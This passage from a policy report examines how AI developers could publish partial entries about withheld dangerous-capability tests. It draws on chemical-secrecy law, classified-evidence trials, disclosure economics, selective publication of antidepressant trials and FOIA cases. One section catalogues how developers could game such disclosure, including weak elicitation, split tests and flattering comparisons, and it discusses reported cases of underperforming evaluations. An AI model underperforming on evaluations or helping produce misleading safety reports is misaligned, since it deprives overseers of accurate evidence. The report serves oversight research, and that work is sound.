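The reason for withholding is easier to trust if the developer wrote its rules for withholding in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds one company's policy too vague on this point, which leaves the company free to decide case by case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators also state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions. Readers lose little if the hidden questions only illustrate a result they can see, but they should give a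 conclusion less weight if the only evidence for it is hidden.

Someone outside the project team should hold the full version. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a technical annex with the prompts, supporting software and scoring criteria for every evaluation. Its general rule is that confidentiality alone should not stop developers from giving important safety information to a regulator with the legal power to see it. A public entry can state what kind of body holds the annex and whether that body's copy is complete.

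An evaluation's findings may become obsolete before the entry's review date. Staufer and colleagues give substantial retraining and a change in how people use the model as examples of events that could cause this. An entry could name a date and one or two such events, and the developer would review the entry at whichever came first.

### Wording from chemical law and secret trials

Whoever fills in the fields must still describe the withheld material without naming it. Lawmakers and judges have dealt with this problem in at least three settings, and the rules in each protect a different interest of the person who cannot see the secret.

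US law on toxic substances lets the public link a danger to the type of chemical that causes it, even when the chemical's exact identity is secret. Under the U.S. Code, a company that wants to keep the identity secret must give the government a generic name it can publish. The name must describe the chemical's structure "as specifically as practicable" while hiding the features that competitors could exploit. For example, a company might write "substituted phenol" instead of a name that specifies every group of atoms attached to the phenol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) requires companies to supply the generic name and a statement certifying the claim when they claim secrecy.

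The agency can then publish a safety study under the generic name, so that toxicologists learn what the study found and roughly what kind of chemical it concerns. But under EPA's *Data from health and safety studies*, a company can hide the chemical's identity in a study only if the name would reveal a manufacturing process or the make-up of a mixture, or if readers do not need it to interpret the study. An AI developer could apply the last test to each field of a public entry, withholding which virus the questions concern but disclosing whether the safeguards were on, because readers need only the latter to interpret the score.

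The same law also lets the government publish production volumes as ranges if exact totals would give away a secret. Most secrecy claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension, although some, such as those for details of manufacturing processes, have no fixed end. Each secret chemical also gets an identifier separate from its real and generic names. The agency uses this identifier in everything it publishes about the chemical and lists it every year with the claim's expiry date. If the claim ends, the agency links the identifier to the real name, which makes the older documents fully readable. A developer could do the same with a test it later declassifies.

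In criminal trials, the aim is to preserve the defendant's ability to use the evidence. Under the U.S. *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980), once a judge has ruled that the defence may use classified information, the prosecution can ask to replace it with a summary or with a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge can allow this only if the substitute gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge normally has to dismiss the charges, but can instead dismiss only some of them, exclude a witness's testimony or decide the disputed issue against the government.

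An entry for an AI test can be judged similarly, by whether a reader could reach the same view of the release decision from it as from the full report. When the result is bad, an admission can be enough, since few readers will need the transcripts to believe a developer that says its model crossed the danger threshold without safeguards. A reassuring result also needs a summary of the evidence. The penalty in the Act also suggests that a developer that cannot describe a test well enough for readers to assess it could still publish the entry, but should not cite the test as public evidence that its model is safe.

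British courts have been more concerned with a person's ability to answer an accusation. In the 2000s, the government could use control orders to restrict terrorism suspects' movements based on evidence the suspects never saw. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, saw the evidence and argued for the suspect, but normally could not consult the suspect after seeing it. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whether a suspect must at least be told the gist of the case against them.

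The government had told one suspect, an Iraqi known as AE, that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training. He could reply only with a general denial. The European Court of Human Rights had recently contrasted such assertions with a claim that someone attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, which an innocent person could answer with an alibi. Lord Phillips followed that ruling. The government could keep the details and sources secret, but had to tell suspects enough to instruct their advocates. If suspects received only general assertions and the case against them depended decisively on secret material, the hearing was unfair, however strong that material was.

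Phillips doubted that this rule would often change the result, since judges needed only reasonable suspicion and would sometimes see overwhelming evidence. But suspicion might rest on a misunderstanding that only the suspect could clear up, and the public would trust the process more if it could see it. In the court below, Lord Justice Sedley had warned that it is easy to think a case unanswerable after hearing only one side. Developers run the same risk when they judge their own tests in private.

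Critics can only doubt a claim like "Our model does not pose a serious biological risk," as with the claim about AE. If the developer instead says "Novices who used the model for one day did no better than novices with a search engine," critics could object that a day is too short, or that the novices had no training in writing prompts. But AE knew where he had been, while outside experts know only what the developer tells them about a secret test, so they need more information about the method than a suspect would need about an alleged meeting.

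### Measuring how much an entry gives away

Information theory gives a rough measure of what an attacker learns from a label. Suppose an attacker knows of 64 routes to some harm, and a developer's secret test covers one of them. If all 64 are equally likely to be the one tested, the attacker is missing 6 bits of information, because identifying the right route takes six yes-or-no answers that each halve the number remaining. A label that cuts the number of possible routes from N to n reveals log₂(N/n) bits.

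If the 64 routes form eight equal families and the entry names the family, it reveals 3 bits and leaves an attacker 8 routes to search. A broader label that divides the routes into four equal groups reveals 2 bits and leaves 16. Readers may lose little from the broader label if they only need to know that the test covered laboratory work.

The groups also need to be of similar size. Suppose the four labels cover 40, 16, 7 and 1 routes. On average, a label then reveals only about 1.4 bits, less than with equal groups. But if the test concerns the one route in the last group, its label reveals all 6 bits. A developer should therefore check how many routes the narrowest label covers, and merge it with another label if there are too few.

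Entries can leak more together than alone, even if the developer never changes the label. For example, a developer might run the same secret test on three versions of a model and publish a result band each time. An attacker could then compare the bands with what the developer has announced about each version.

| Model version | What the attacker sees | Routes left | Total given away |
|---|---|---|---|
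| First | The entry has a four-way label | 16 | 2 bits |
| Second | The model can now read images, and the result rises. Only 4 of the 16 routes depend on images | 4 | 4 bits |
| Third | The developer has removed some scientific papers from the training data, and the result falls. Only 2 of the 4 routes depend on those papers | 2 | 5 bits |

Each entry would pass a safety check on its own, but together they narrow the attacker's choice to two. Real inferences would be less certain, because a new model usually improves in many ways at once and a better result would not prove that images were the cause. The example still shows why someone at the developer should compare each draft with all earlier entries and with the company's public announcements. Wide result bands help by hiding small changes. Using the same four labels every time also helps. If one entry sorted the routes by laboratory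 skill and the next by equipment, and the two groupings were independent, the two labels together would reveal 4 bits of information.

A permanent identifier makes it easier for everyone, including attackers, to compare entries for the same test. Without it, honest readers could not tell whether a model's result improved because the developer had switched to an easier test. Attackers could often match the entries without the identifier, using the type of test and the size of the comparison group, so it seems better to keep it and make the other fields less precise. If a test covers so few routes that even a less precise entry would be unsafe, the developer could combine several tests in one entry.

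The calculation depends on a list of routes that the developer has to guess, and it assumes that attackers think all routes equally likely, which real attackers don't. A specialist may already know which route works and learn nothing from the label. An attacker with a capable model might try all 16 remaining routes. Bits measure only how much the attacker's search has narrowed, not how much harm each route could do. So the calculation is most useful for comparing two wordings of the same entry, and cannot show that either is safe.

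### One entry in three versions

The next table describes an invented test in which a developer gave an invented model, Heron 4, written questions about solving laboratory problems. Without safeguards, the model did better than human experts, so the developer decided not to offer it for download. Square brackets stand for details that a careless writer might include.

| Field | Poor | Over-revealing | Sound |
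|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and date | Internal safety test, 2026 | BIO-07, 9 to 11 June 2026, at [named laboratory] | BIO-07, second quarter of 2026; we also ran it on Heron 3 |
| Model version | Our latest model | Heron 4, [internal file name and storage location] | Heron 4 as released, and the same model without safeguards |
| Risk domain | Misuse | Growing [named virus] | Biological weapons |
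| Type of test | Rigorous expert evaluation | Questions on why [named technique] fails | Written questions on laboratory problems; graders did not know which answers came from the model |
| Number of items | Extensive | 163, including 12 based on [named paper] | 100 to 200, as for Heron 3 |
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards in place | Off; we bypassed them with [described method] | Both on and off; the model refused under 1% of questions with them off and over 95% with them on |
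| Comparison group | Leading experts | 14 virologists at [named laboratory] | 10 to 20 biologists with doctorates, who had eight hours and internet access but no AI |
| Result band | Low risk | 71%, up from 38% for Heron 3, and 94% on [named step] | Safeguards off: average and best run above the experts' average, our threshold since before the test. Safeguards on: both below it |
| Effect on release | The results informed our decision | We now block questions about [named step] only | Primary evidence for our decision to offer access only through our own service, with biological filters |
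| Reason for withholding | Safety and confidentiality | A novice could use the answers to carry out [named technique] | Questions and answers: they contain working methods. Exact scores: changes between versions could show which methods matter. Neither omission affects our conclusion |
| Who has seen the full version | Trusted partners | [Named scientists], who keep copies at [address] | A government testing institute has all questions, answers and scores |
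| Review date | When appropriate | When [named supplier] starts checking its customers | Second quarter of 2027, or earlier if we retrain the model |

The developer could defend every statement in the poor version. The model did score below the threshold with safeguards on, so "low risk" is arguably true. But readers would not learn the test's most important finding, that the same model beat the experts with safeguards off. They would also have no specific claim to dispute, much like AE.

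In the over-revealing version, some of the less obvious fields are dangerous too. Someone checking it would quickly remove the virus's name from the risk domain, but might overlook the review date, which reveals that a supplier does not yet check who is buying. The field for the effect on release is just as bad, because an attacker can learn from it that the filter covers only one step. Even an honest justification for secrecy can leak information by confirming that the hidden answers work.

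The sound version still helps an attacker a little. It reveals that Heron 4 without safeguards is better than a biologist at solving some laboratory problems, which gives people a reason to steal the model or look for ways around its filters. The developer could reduce this risk by removing the result band, but readers could no longer judge whether the restrictions on the model were strong enough. In this case publishing the band seems right, because the decision to forbid downloads already suggests that the model is dangerous, and the entry doesn't include any technique to try.

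## How a developer could game partial disclosure

The developer that wrote the sound entry for Heron 4 wanted readers to understand its result. A developer that mainly wants to look safe could fill in the same twelve fields and still mislead readers, because it chooses which tests to run, which to list and which results to call hazardous. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly among companies deciding what to tell investors. Medical researchers have measured what happens when drug companies make such choices.

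### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose every AI developer has tested its model and knows its safety score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). A developer can either publish its true score or say nothing. Readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent developers.

If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume a score of 0.5, so every developer with a higher score would do better by publishing. The remaining silent developers would average 0.25, and those with scores above 0.25 would publish too. The next average would be 0.125, and this would continue until only a developer with the worst possible score had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981, and Smith teaches it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*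 using the example of students who can choose whether to reveal their grades. If AI developers behaved this way, nobody would need to force them to publish.

According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence someone has and the person can't prove a lack of it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who keep quiet about forecasts even though releasing them would not hurt the business. Because some managers have no forecast and can't prove it, a manager with a bad forecast can stay silent and hope investors assume there isn't one.

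### How much an excuse can hide

We can use Dye's idea to calculate which scores a developer would hide. Let h be the probability that a developer has no publishable result, regardless of how safe its model is. A developer that has such a result publishes it if the score is at least some threshold t, and otherwise stays silent.

Two groups are then silent. A share h of all developers has nothing to publish, and their models' true scores average 1/2. A further share, (1 − h)t, is hiding scores below t, which average t/2. Readers can't tell the groups apart, so they assume the average of both:

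(h × 1/2 + (1 − h)t × t/2) ÷ (h + (1 − h)t)

A developer with a score of exactly t must do equally well either way, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying both sides by twice the denominator and collecting the terms gives

(1 − h)t² + 2ht − h = 0

The positive solution is t = (√h − h)/(1 − h), which simplifies to t = √h/(1 + √h). By the same algebra, a share √h of all developers is silent, which gives the last two columns of this table.

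| Chance of no publishable result (h) | Developers hide scores below (t) | Share of all developers hiding a score | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Making the excuse rarer helps less than one might expect. When h falls from 0.5 to 0.1, about as many developers hide a score, although the scores they hide are worse. Even an excuse that is true only 1% of the time lets developers hide the worst 9% of results. Readers should also become much more suspicious of silence as h falls, since at 0.1 about two-thirds of silent developers are hiding a score.

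A complete register would remove the excuse that no test took place. But a developer could then list the test and write that the result is too hazardous to publish. Sometimes this would be true, and readers could not tell when, so the same calculation would apply with h as the chance that a result is truly unpublishable. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that Dye's model is equivalent to one in which disclosure costs either nothing or an infinite amount, and only the company knows which. This fits claims about hazards fairly well, because publishing a working recipe for a pathogen is unacceptable, while publishing a harmless score costs almost nothing.

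Requiring a separate reason for withholding each part of an entry would limit this excuse. If developers had to publish a result band unless publishing the band itself would be dangerous, h for that field would be small, though the table shows that some bad results would still stay hidden.

Trade secrecy can keep a result hidden even when everyone knows it exists. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 0.1 points, perhaps because rivals learn something. The developer will then publish only if its score is at least 0.1 above what readers assume silent developers scored. If t is the lowest score it publishes, readers assume t/2 for silent developers, so t − 0.1 = t/2, and the developer hides every score below 0.2. A register doesn't prevent this, because the developer isn't hiding the result's existence.

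### When the hazardous results are the bad ones

So far we have assumed that good and bad results are equally likely to be unpublishable. That is reasonable if the hazard is in the questions, but less so if it is in the transcripts, because a successful answer may contain working instructions and a failed one may not.

Bertomeu and colleagues' framework allows the chance that a result is unpublishable to depend on the result. If that chance is 1 minus the safety score, for example, a model that scores 0.9 has a 10% chance of an unpublishable result and one that scores 0.1 has a 90% chance. The average chance is still one half, but the threshold now solves t³ + 3t = 1, which gives about 0.32 instead of 0.41. Only about 5% of developers choose to hide a score, compared with 21% before, partly because fewer bad scores are publishable.

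However, the published record would look too good even if every developer were honest. The publishable scores would average 0.67, while all the scores average 0.5. A developer with a safe model and a hazardous transcript would also suffer, since readers would now assume a score of 0.32. That developer would have good reason to want a trusted outsider to confirm the result.

Developers could prevent much of this by deciding what to withhold before they run the test. If a developer has already classified the questions as hazardous and promised to publish the result band, it can't later withhold the band because it is embarrassing. Some tests will produce an unexpected hazard, so the rule needs an exception, and the entry should state when the developer used it.

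Real companies are not quite as calculating as these models assume. Smith points out that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits, and Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in companies' earnings forecasts. Readers are also less calculating than the models assume. Few will work out what a missing test implies, and those who have never heard of the test have no way to do so.

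### What drug companies left out

A company seeking US approval for a new medicine must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them. The agency's files therefore work like a nearly complete register of these trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The counts below come from a review, *Reporting bias in medical research*.

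| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published with the same conclusion | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals reported positive results for 94% of the trials they covered, while the FDA's figure for all the trials was 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

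Dye would have predicted the 22 missing trials. Journal readers didn't know how many trials there had been, so they couldn't easily correct for the missing ones. The economic models don't cover the 11 trials published as positive, because they assume that whatever a company publishes is true and so leave out the possibility of it presenting a bad result as a good one.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). The same researchers put the figure for negative trials of older antidepressants at 11%. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effect about half as much as the older drugs'.

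Public registration probably contributed. Requirements to register trials began in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of the newer trials, and all 22 were published. Of the eight trials without a number, six were not published, and all six were negative. This doesn't prove that registration was the cause, since the sample is small and the unregistered trials may have differed in other ways.

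Registration was less effective against slanted reporting. The FDA judged two registered trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine negative, but a single article covering both reported a statistically significant benefit. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 antidepressant trials including the original 74, found ten negative trials that were published as positive. The articles either left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance to decide whether the drug works, with a secondary one. The researchers could detect the switch because the companies had already registered their plans with the FDA. Another five articles reported negative results but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked.

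An AI register would have to record both that a developer ran a test and what it planned to measure, and somebody would have to compare the plan with the published result. An AI test is also easier to hide than a drug trial, which involves hundreds of patients and takes months. A developer can run an automated benchmark many times in a day, and US developers have no duty comparable to that of drug companies to give an agency every result.

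### Eight tactics and what it costs to stop them

The next table lists the main ways a developer could make a set of entries look better than the underlying evidence, with a countermeasure for each.

| Tactic | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not running a test | A fixed list of expected tests, with an entry for each one skipped | Staff spend time on tests that no longer matter |
| Running it informally | An entry for any trial run that influences a decision | Staff may explore less, or write less down |
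| Splitting or merging tests | Deciding before the first run which results to report together | Narrow entries tell attackers more |
| Weak elicitation (not trying hard to get the best out of the model) | Reporting the effort and number of attempts, and letting outsiders repeat some tests | Money, time and wider access to an unguarded model |
| Flattering comparisons | Choosing the comparison and danger threshold in advance | Expert groups are expensive, and an early threshold may prove wrong |
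| Vague labels | Shared terms with fixed definitions | Unusual tests fit badly |
| Late entries | Registering each test before it starts, with a deadline for the result | An early entry may reveal an unannounced model |
| Hinting at secret strength | Making no public claim about a result that the entry doesn't support | Urgent warnings take longer |

The best-documented examples in AI date from 2024 and 2025, and most look more like haste than fraud. Cases from other industries give less reason for trust. McCaslin and colleagues point out that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

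### Keeping a test off the list

The easiest way to avoid a bad result is not to run the test. A register of completed tests can't reveal this, so someone has to list in advance what developers should test for. A company could skip a listed test for a good reason, such as a model too weak to attempt the task, but it would have to give the reason publicly. Developers might also follow the list instead of thinking about what to test, and run last year's biology questions while nobody tests a new ability that its writers didn't foresee.

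Informal testing is harder to control. Suppose an engineer spends an afternoon asking a new model about nerve agents and gets alarming answers. If the company then decides not to commission a proper study, it has no test to report, even though its staff have learned what the study would probably have found. Requiring developers to report every informal test would overwhelm readers with trivial entries and discourage engineers from testing. A narrower rule would cover informal tests only when they affected a decision, including a decision not to test further. That rule would still depend on developers keeping honest notes, and staff would have a reason not to take notes if they had to be reported.

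### Making a weak result look strong

Splitting a test lets a developer publish a score that is low by chance. If a model gets about half of 100 independent questions about weapons right, and the developer divides them into ten tests of ten questions, there is roughly an 85% chance that the model scores 30% or less on at least one. The developer could publish that one and withhold the others as hazardous. Merging tests can hide a high score. A model that correctly answers 16 of 20 laboratory questions and 16 of 80 general ones has a worrying 80% on the part that matters, but a combined score of only 32%.

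Merging has a precedent in medicine. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* cites research in which 41.1% of the studies with negative results appeared only in pooled analyses, while 96.3% of those with positive results had their own article. Setting the groups before the first run would prevent both tricks, but if the groups are too narrow, the entries will reveal too much.

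Weak elicitation is the tactic with the most evidence behind it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects several cases from company reports. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research skills and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On some tasks from another research test, Anthropic reported 0.21 for a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, though Anthropic noted that the two figures were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's, but allows that there might be a good reason and wants Anthropic to explain the difference.

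Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the public reports contain too little for a systematic study. The examples also don't show that anyone held a model back on purpose. An honest team in a hurry would get the same low scores, and an outsider would find it almost impossible to prove that the scores were low on purpose. So it makes more sense to require developers to describe the effort they put into the tests than to look for bad intent. Independently repeating a sample of the tests would be better still, but it would give more people access to a model without safeguards.

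A developer can also choose test conditions that favor it. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. At the time, Google let customers retrain versions of the model on any data they liked, which made the safeguards easy to remove. The published results therefore described a safer product than the one some customers could build.

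Comparisons can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it had released with stricter protection. But as Stein-Perlman notes, a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model was still below its danger threshold, or what result would have changed that judgment. McCaslin and colleagues add that companies advertising their models' general abilities have compared them with rivals' outdated scores and tested many versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. They warn that the same could happen with safety tests.

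Changing a test can mislead people even when the change is an improvement. OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. Models tend to score lower on harder questions, and a lower score on a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look safer. McCaslin and colleagues object to poor documentation of such changes, not to the changes themselves. Anthropic's treatment of another biology benchmark was less defensible. The company wrote that the test could no longer rule out danger in Claude Sonnet 3.7 because models had become too good at it. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic then reported the same test for Claude 4 without repeating the warning. An entry with a permanent identifier should carry such warnings forward.

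A developer can game partial disclosure with vague labels, without manipulating the test. For one group of hacking exercises, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of the three. Readers couldn't tell whether the new model had passed all three. Giving a number would not have compromised security. Shared definitions would help most with words like "low-refusal" and "without guardrails", but they are hard to write for the first test of its kind.

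### Timing and publicity

A late entry can be as useful to a developer as a missing one. Customers and journalists pay most attention when a model comes out, so a bad result that appears six months later does less damage. The delay also gives the developer time to decide afterwards what the test was for, much as researchers changed the primary outcome in some antidepressant trials. Registering the test plan beforehand removes that freedom. If the plan would reveal an unannounced model, the entry could stay sealed until launch, provided outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered it.

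Secrecy can also make a model look more powerful than it is. Investors and corporate customers may want the strongest model, and a company that says "We can't describe what it did in testing" invites them to imagine something impressive. Nobody can verify the statement, which economists would call cheap talk, so the company risks little by making it even if the withheld result was ordinary. Developers should therefore have to support alarming claims about withheld tests as well as reassuring ones. Emergencies seem to require an exception, because a developer that finds a serious weakness in widely used software shouldn't have to finish an entry before warning people.

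### Whether penalties help

SB 53 relies on fines to enforce its ban on misleading statements, but theoretical results differ on whether higher penalties increase disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a 2017 result by Dye in which making sellers pay more for hiding bad news leads them to disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation if the seller was hiding something will pay more for an asset that comes with no information, which makes silence more profitable. In the paper's own model, however, higher damages can make a company switch to full disclosure sooner.

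Dye's paradox probably matters little for AI safety. It depends on the penalty going to the deceived buyer, whereas SB 53 imposes a civil penalty that only the state can seek. The bigger problem is that somebody has to discover the hidden result first, and a US court case shows how hard that can be even for a judge with the power to demand documents.

### Islamic Shura Council v. FBI

In May 2006, six Muslim organisations and five individuals in Southern California asked the FBI for any records of its surveillance of them. The FBI told nine of them it had found no records, and gave the other two a total of four pages. After they sued, it released about 120 more pages, with large parts blacked out as "outside the scope" of the request. The requesters questioned how so much could fall outside such a broad request.

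According to Carney (2011), the trial judge in *Islamic Shura Council v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, the government assured the court that it had handed over every passage that mentioned the requesters. In April 2009, Carney ordered the government to produce the uncensored pages for him to read in private. An FBI official then admitted in a new sworn statement that some of the material marked "outside the scope" did answer the request. The FBI had also found many other relevant documents and told neither the requesters nor the court that they existed.

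The government argued that national security had required it to mislead the court. It relied on a 1986 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act that lets agencies treat three kinds of records as if the Act did not cover them: those on criminal investigations unknown to their targets, those on secret informants, and FBI intelligence or terrorism files whose existence is classified. Under 1987 guidance, an agency could tell a requester that no such records existed but had to tell a judge the truth in private. Carney wrote that the government "cannot, under any circumstance, affirmatively mislead the Court".

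Carney planned to publish this ruling, and the government appealed. Schroeder (2011), in *Islamic Shura Council v. FBI*, agreed that the Act does not let an agency hide relevant records from a court, but found that the ruling contained sensitive information. Carney therefore issued a shorter version, in which he told the requesters that the FBI had more documents, but not how many or what kind. He thought admitting their existence did no harm, because the FBI had already released some records and cited law enforcement exemptions for others. The requesters received none of the additional documents, because Carney had concluded that the FBI could legally withhold them.

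In November 2011, Carney ordered the government to pay a financial sanction. The Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2011) records the government's defence that there had been a "misunderstanding" about the word "responsive". The Ninth Circuit's *Islamic Shura Council of So. Cal. v. FBI* (2014) reversed the sanction because the requesters had asked for it after Carney ruled on the underlying dispute, which was too late under the rule they had used. The judges acknowledged that the requesters could not have asked before the deception came to light, so the government's secrecy in effect protected it from paying for its false statements. A rule against hiding AI tests should avoid this by starting any deadline when outsiders learn of the test.

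By labelling material "outside the scope", the FBI implied that it had nothing relevant to explain, whereas redacting the material under an exemption would have meant admitting that it was relevant and giving a reason for hiding it. A developer could do the same by calling an awkward test "exploratory" or "outside our framework". Whoever checks a register would therefore need to see some of the work that the developer left off it, as Carney did in the FBI case, as well as the full versions of the listed tests.

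The Justice Department changed its practice in September 2012. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had withdrawn a proposed regulation on these responses and issued guidance instead. Under the department's *Implementing FOIA's Statutory Exclusion Provisions*, agencies that might hold such records now include a standard notice in every reply. The notice explains that FOIA excludes three kinds of records, that the reply covers only the rest, and that including the notice doesn't indicate whether excluded records exist. An agency must also consult a central office before using an exclusion, and publish each year how often it used one. In the 2011 financial year, agencies used exclusions in fewer than 178 of 631,424 requests, or under 0.03%.

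The annual count would be especially useful for AI because it would show roughly how often developers use the excuse. Each developer could report what share of its test results it withheld entirely as too hazardous. The figure would reveal nothing about any particular test, but a company that withheld 40% when similar companies withheld 5% would have to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, since a developer that runs more tests on pathogens will have more results to withhold.

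## Evidence that holders of information withhold too much, and what limits it

A developer's yearly withholding rate would measure how often it keeps results secret, but not how often it needs to. Someone else has to examine the withheld results to determine that. US officials have reviewed classified documents this way for decades, and confidential data from chemical companies since 2016, and have often decided that more should be released. Applying their statistics to AI requires care, because reviewers rarely see a representative sample, and because a count of unnecessary secrets doesn't include the harm that necessary ones prevented.

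### Appeals over classified documents

Anyone can ask a US agency to declassify a particular document. If the agency refuses or misses its deadline, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments, the intelligence services and the National Archives. The panel decides by majority vote, and only the President can overrule it. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) explains that members with a more balanced view can therefore outvote an agency that wants to keep a forty-year-old document secret.

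Between 1996 and 2019 the panel ruled on 3,168 documents, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). It released 998 in full (32%) and 1,367 in part (43%), and kept 803 secret (25%). In the 2024 financial year it decided only 14 appeals, covering 33 documents, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supports the panel. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret. A single year's rate means little with numbers this small. For example, the panel upheld secrecy for 23% of documents in the 2018 financial year and 47% in the next.

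Agencies may wrongly classify far fewer than three-quarters of their secrets, even if the panel releases that share of the documents it sees. Suppose an agency holds 1,000 secret documents, of which 100 no longer need protection. Historians who know the subject challenge 50 of those 100 and only 18 of the other 900. If the panel judges every case correctly, it will release 50 of the 68 documents it sees, or 74%, although only 10% of the agency's secrets were needless.

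The real appellants are just as unusual. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) counted 1,195 pending appeals, 820 of them filed by three researchers. Few journalists use the process, because a decision routinely takes more than ten years. Results also vary with the requester. Between 2015 and 2019, the panel released at least part of 227 of the 244 documents sought by one historian, Peter Pesavento, but only 66 of the 95 sought by another, William Burr.

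Not every release overturns a refusal. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that more than half of the appeals waiting in August 2026 had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. The panel also judges whether a document needs protection now, often decades after it was classified. In 2024 it released 1961 papers on US involvement in Laos that had been entirely secret, and they may well have deserved protection in 1961. Age doesn't guarantee release, though. ISOO's *ISCAP Releases from November 2024* (2025) describes a batch of decisions in which the panel published a CIA analysis of South Vietnam's new military government of 1963 but kept a 1989 cable by the national security adviser entirely secret.

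For AI developers, this record mainly supports the concern that information seems to stay secret after the reasons for secrecy have passed when nobody has to review it. The record can't show how many of this year's withheld test results would be safe to publish.

### Confidentiality claims by chemical companies

The Environmental Protection Agency's reviews are a closer match for AI because the secrets belong to companies and the agency reviews claims without waiting for a complaint. Since Congress reformed chemicals law in 2016, EPA has generally had to check any claim that the identity of a chemical on the market is confidential. For other kinds of information, it reviews every fourth submission that contains a confidentiality claim.

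EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers 10,693 final decisions on cases received up to April 2025. EPA approved all of the company's confidentiality claims in 6,483 cases, denied all of them in 3,042, and approved some and denied others in 1,168. So in 39% of decided cases, the company had claimed confidentiality for at least some information it was not entitled to withhold.

This sample also leaves out 573 cases in which companies withdrew their claims and 4,006 that turned out to be exempt from review. Congress exempted some claims about chemical identity from both justification and review, and the D.C. Circuit (2024) has held that companies need not justify these later either. Nobody knows how many of the exempt claims would survive a check. EPA also lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but its other totals leave only about 7,500, so at least one of these figures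 must be wrong.

The larger problem is that the denial rate has changed so much. Richard Denison, a scientist at the US advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, analysed EPA's first published list of decisions from December 2019. The middle row of the table comes from an archived copy of EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

| Period covered | Decisions | All claims approved | Split | All claims denied |
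|---|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2019 | 667 | 91% | 6% | 2% |
| To June 2020 | 1,581 | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| To April 2025 | 10,693 | 61% | 11% | 28% |

Both of the first two rows cover cases going back to 2016, so companies can't have become that much more secretive in between. EPA must have reached a worse batch of claims, or started to judge them more strictly. (It also changed how it counts cases in 2021, which makes the last row only roughly comparable.)

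Denison argued in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* that the early reviewers had been too lenient. EPA had justified 608 approvals with the same sentence, which was little more than a statement that the company had met the legal requirements. In one public file, a single blank page replaced an eight-page safety data sheet, even though the law does not let companies hide the health information in such a document. If an AI regulator announced that it had approved 98% of redactions, readers would need to know how carefully it had reviewed them.

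The 39% figure is better evidence that companies claim confidentiality too often when claiming it is easy. It applies best to the benchmarks and prompting techniques that AI developers describe as proprietary. It is very weak evidence about whether instructions for growing a pathogen are withheld too often, because chemical companies were protecting their sales, and EPA denied some claims simply because the information was already public.

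### Company contracts after 2019

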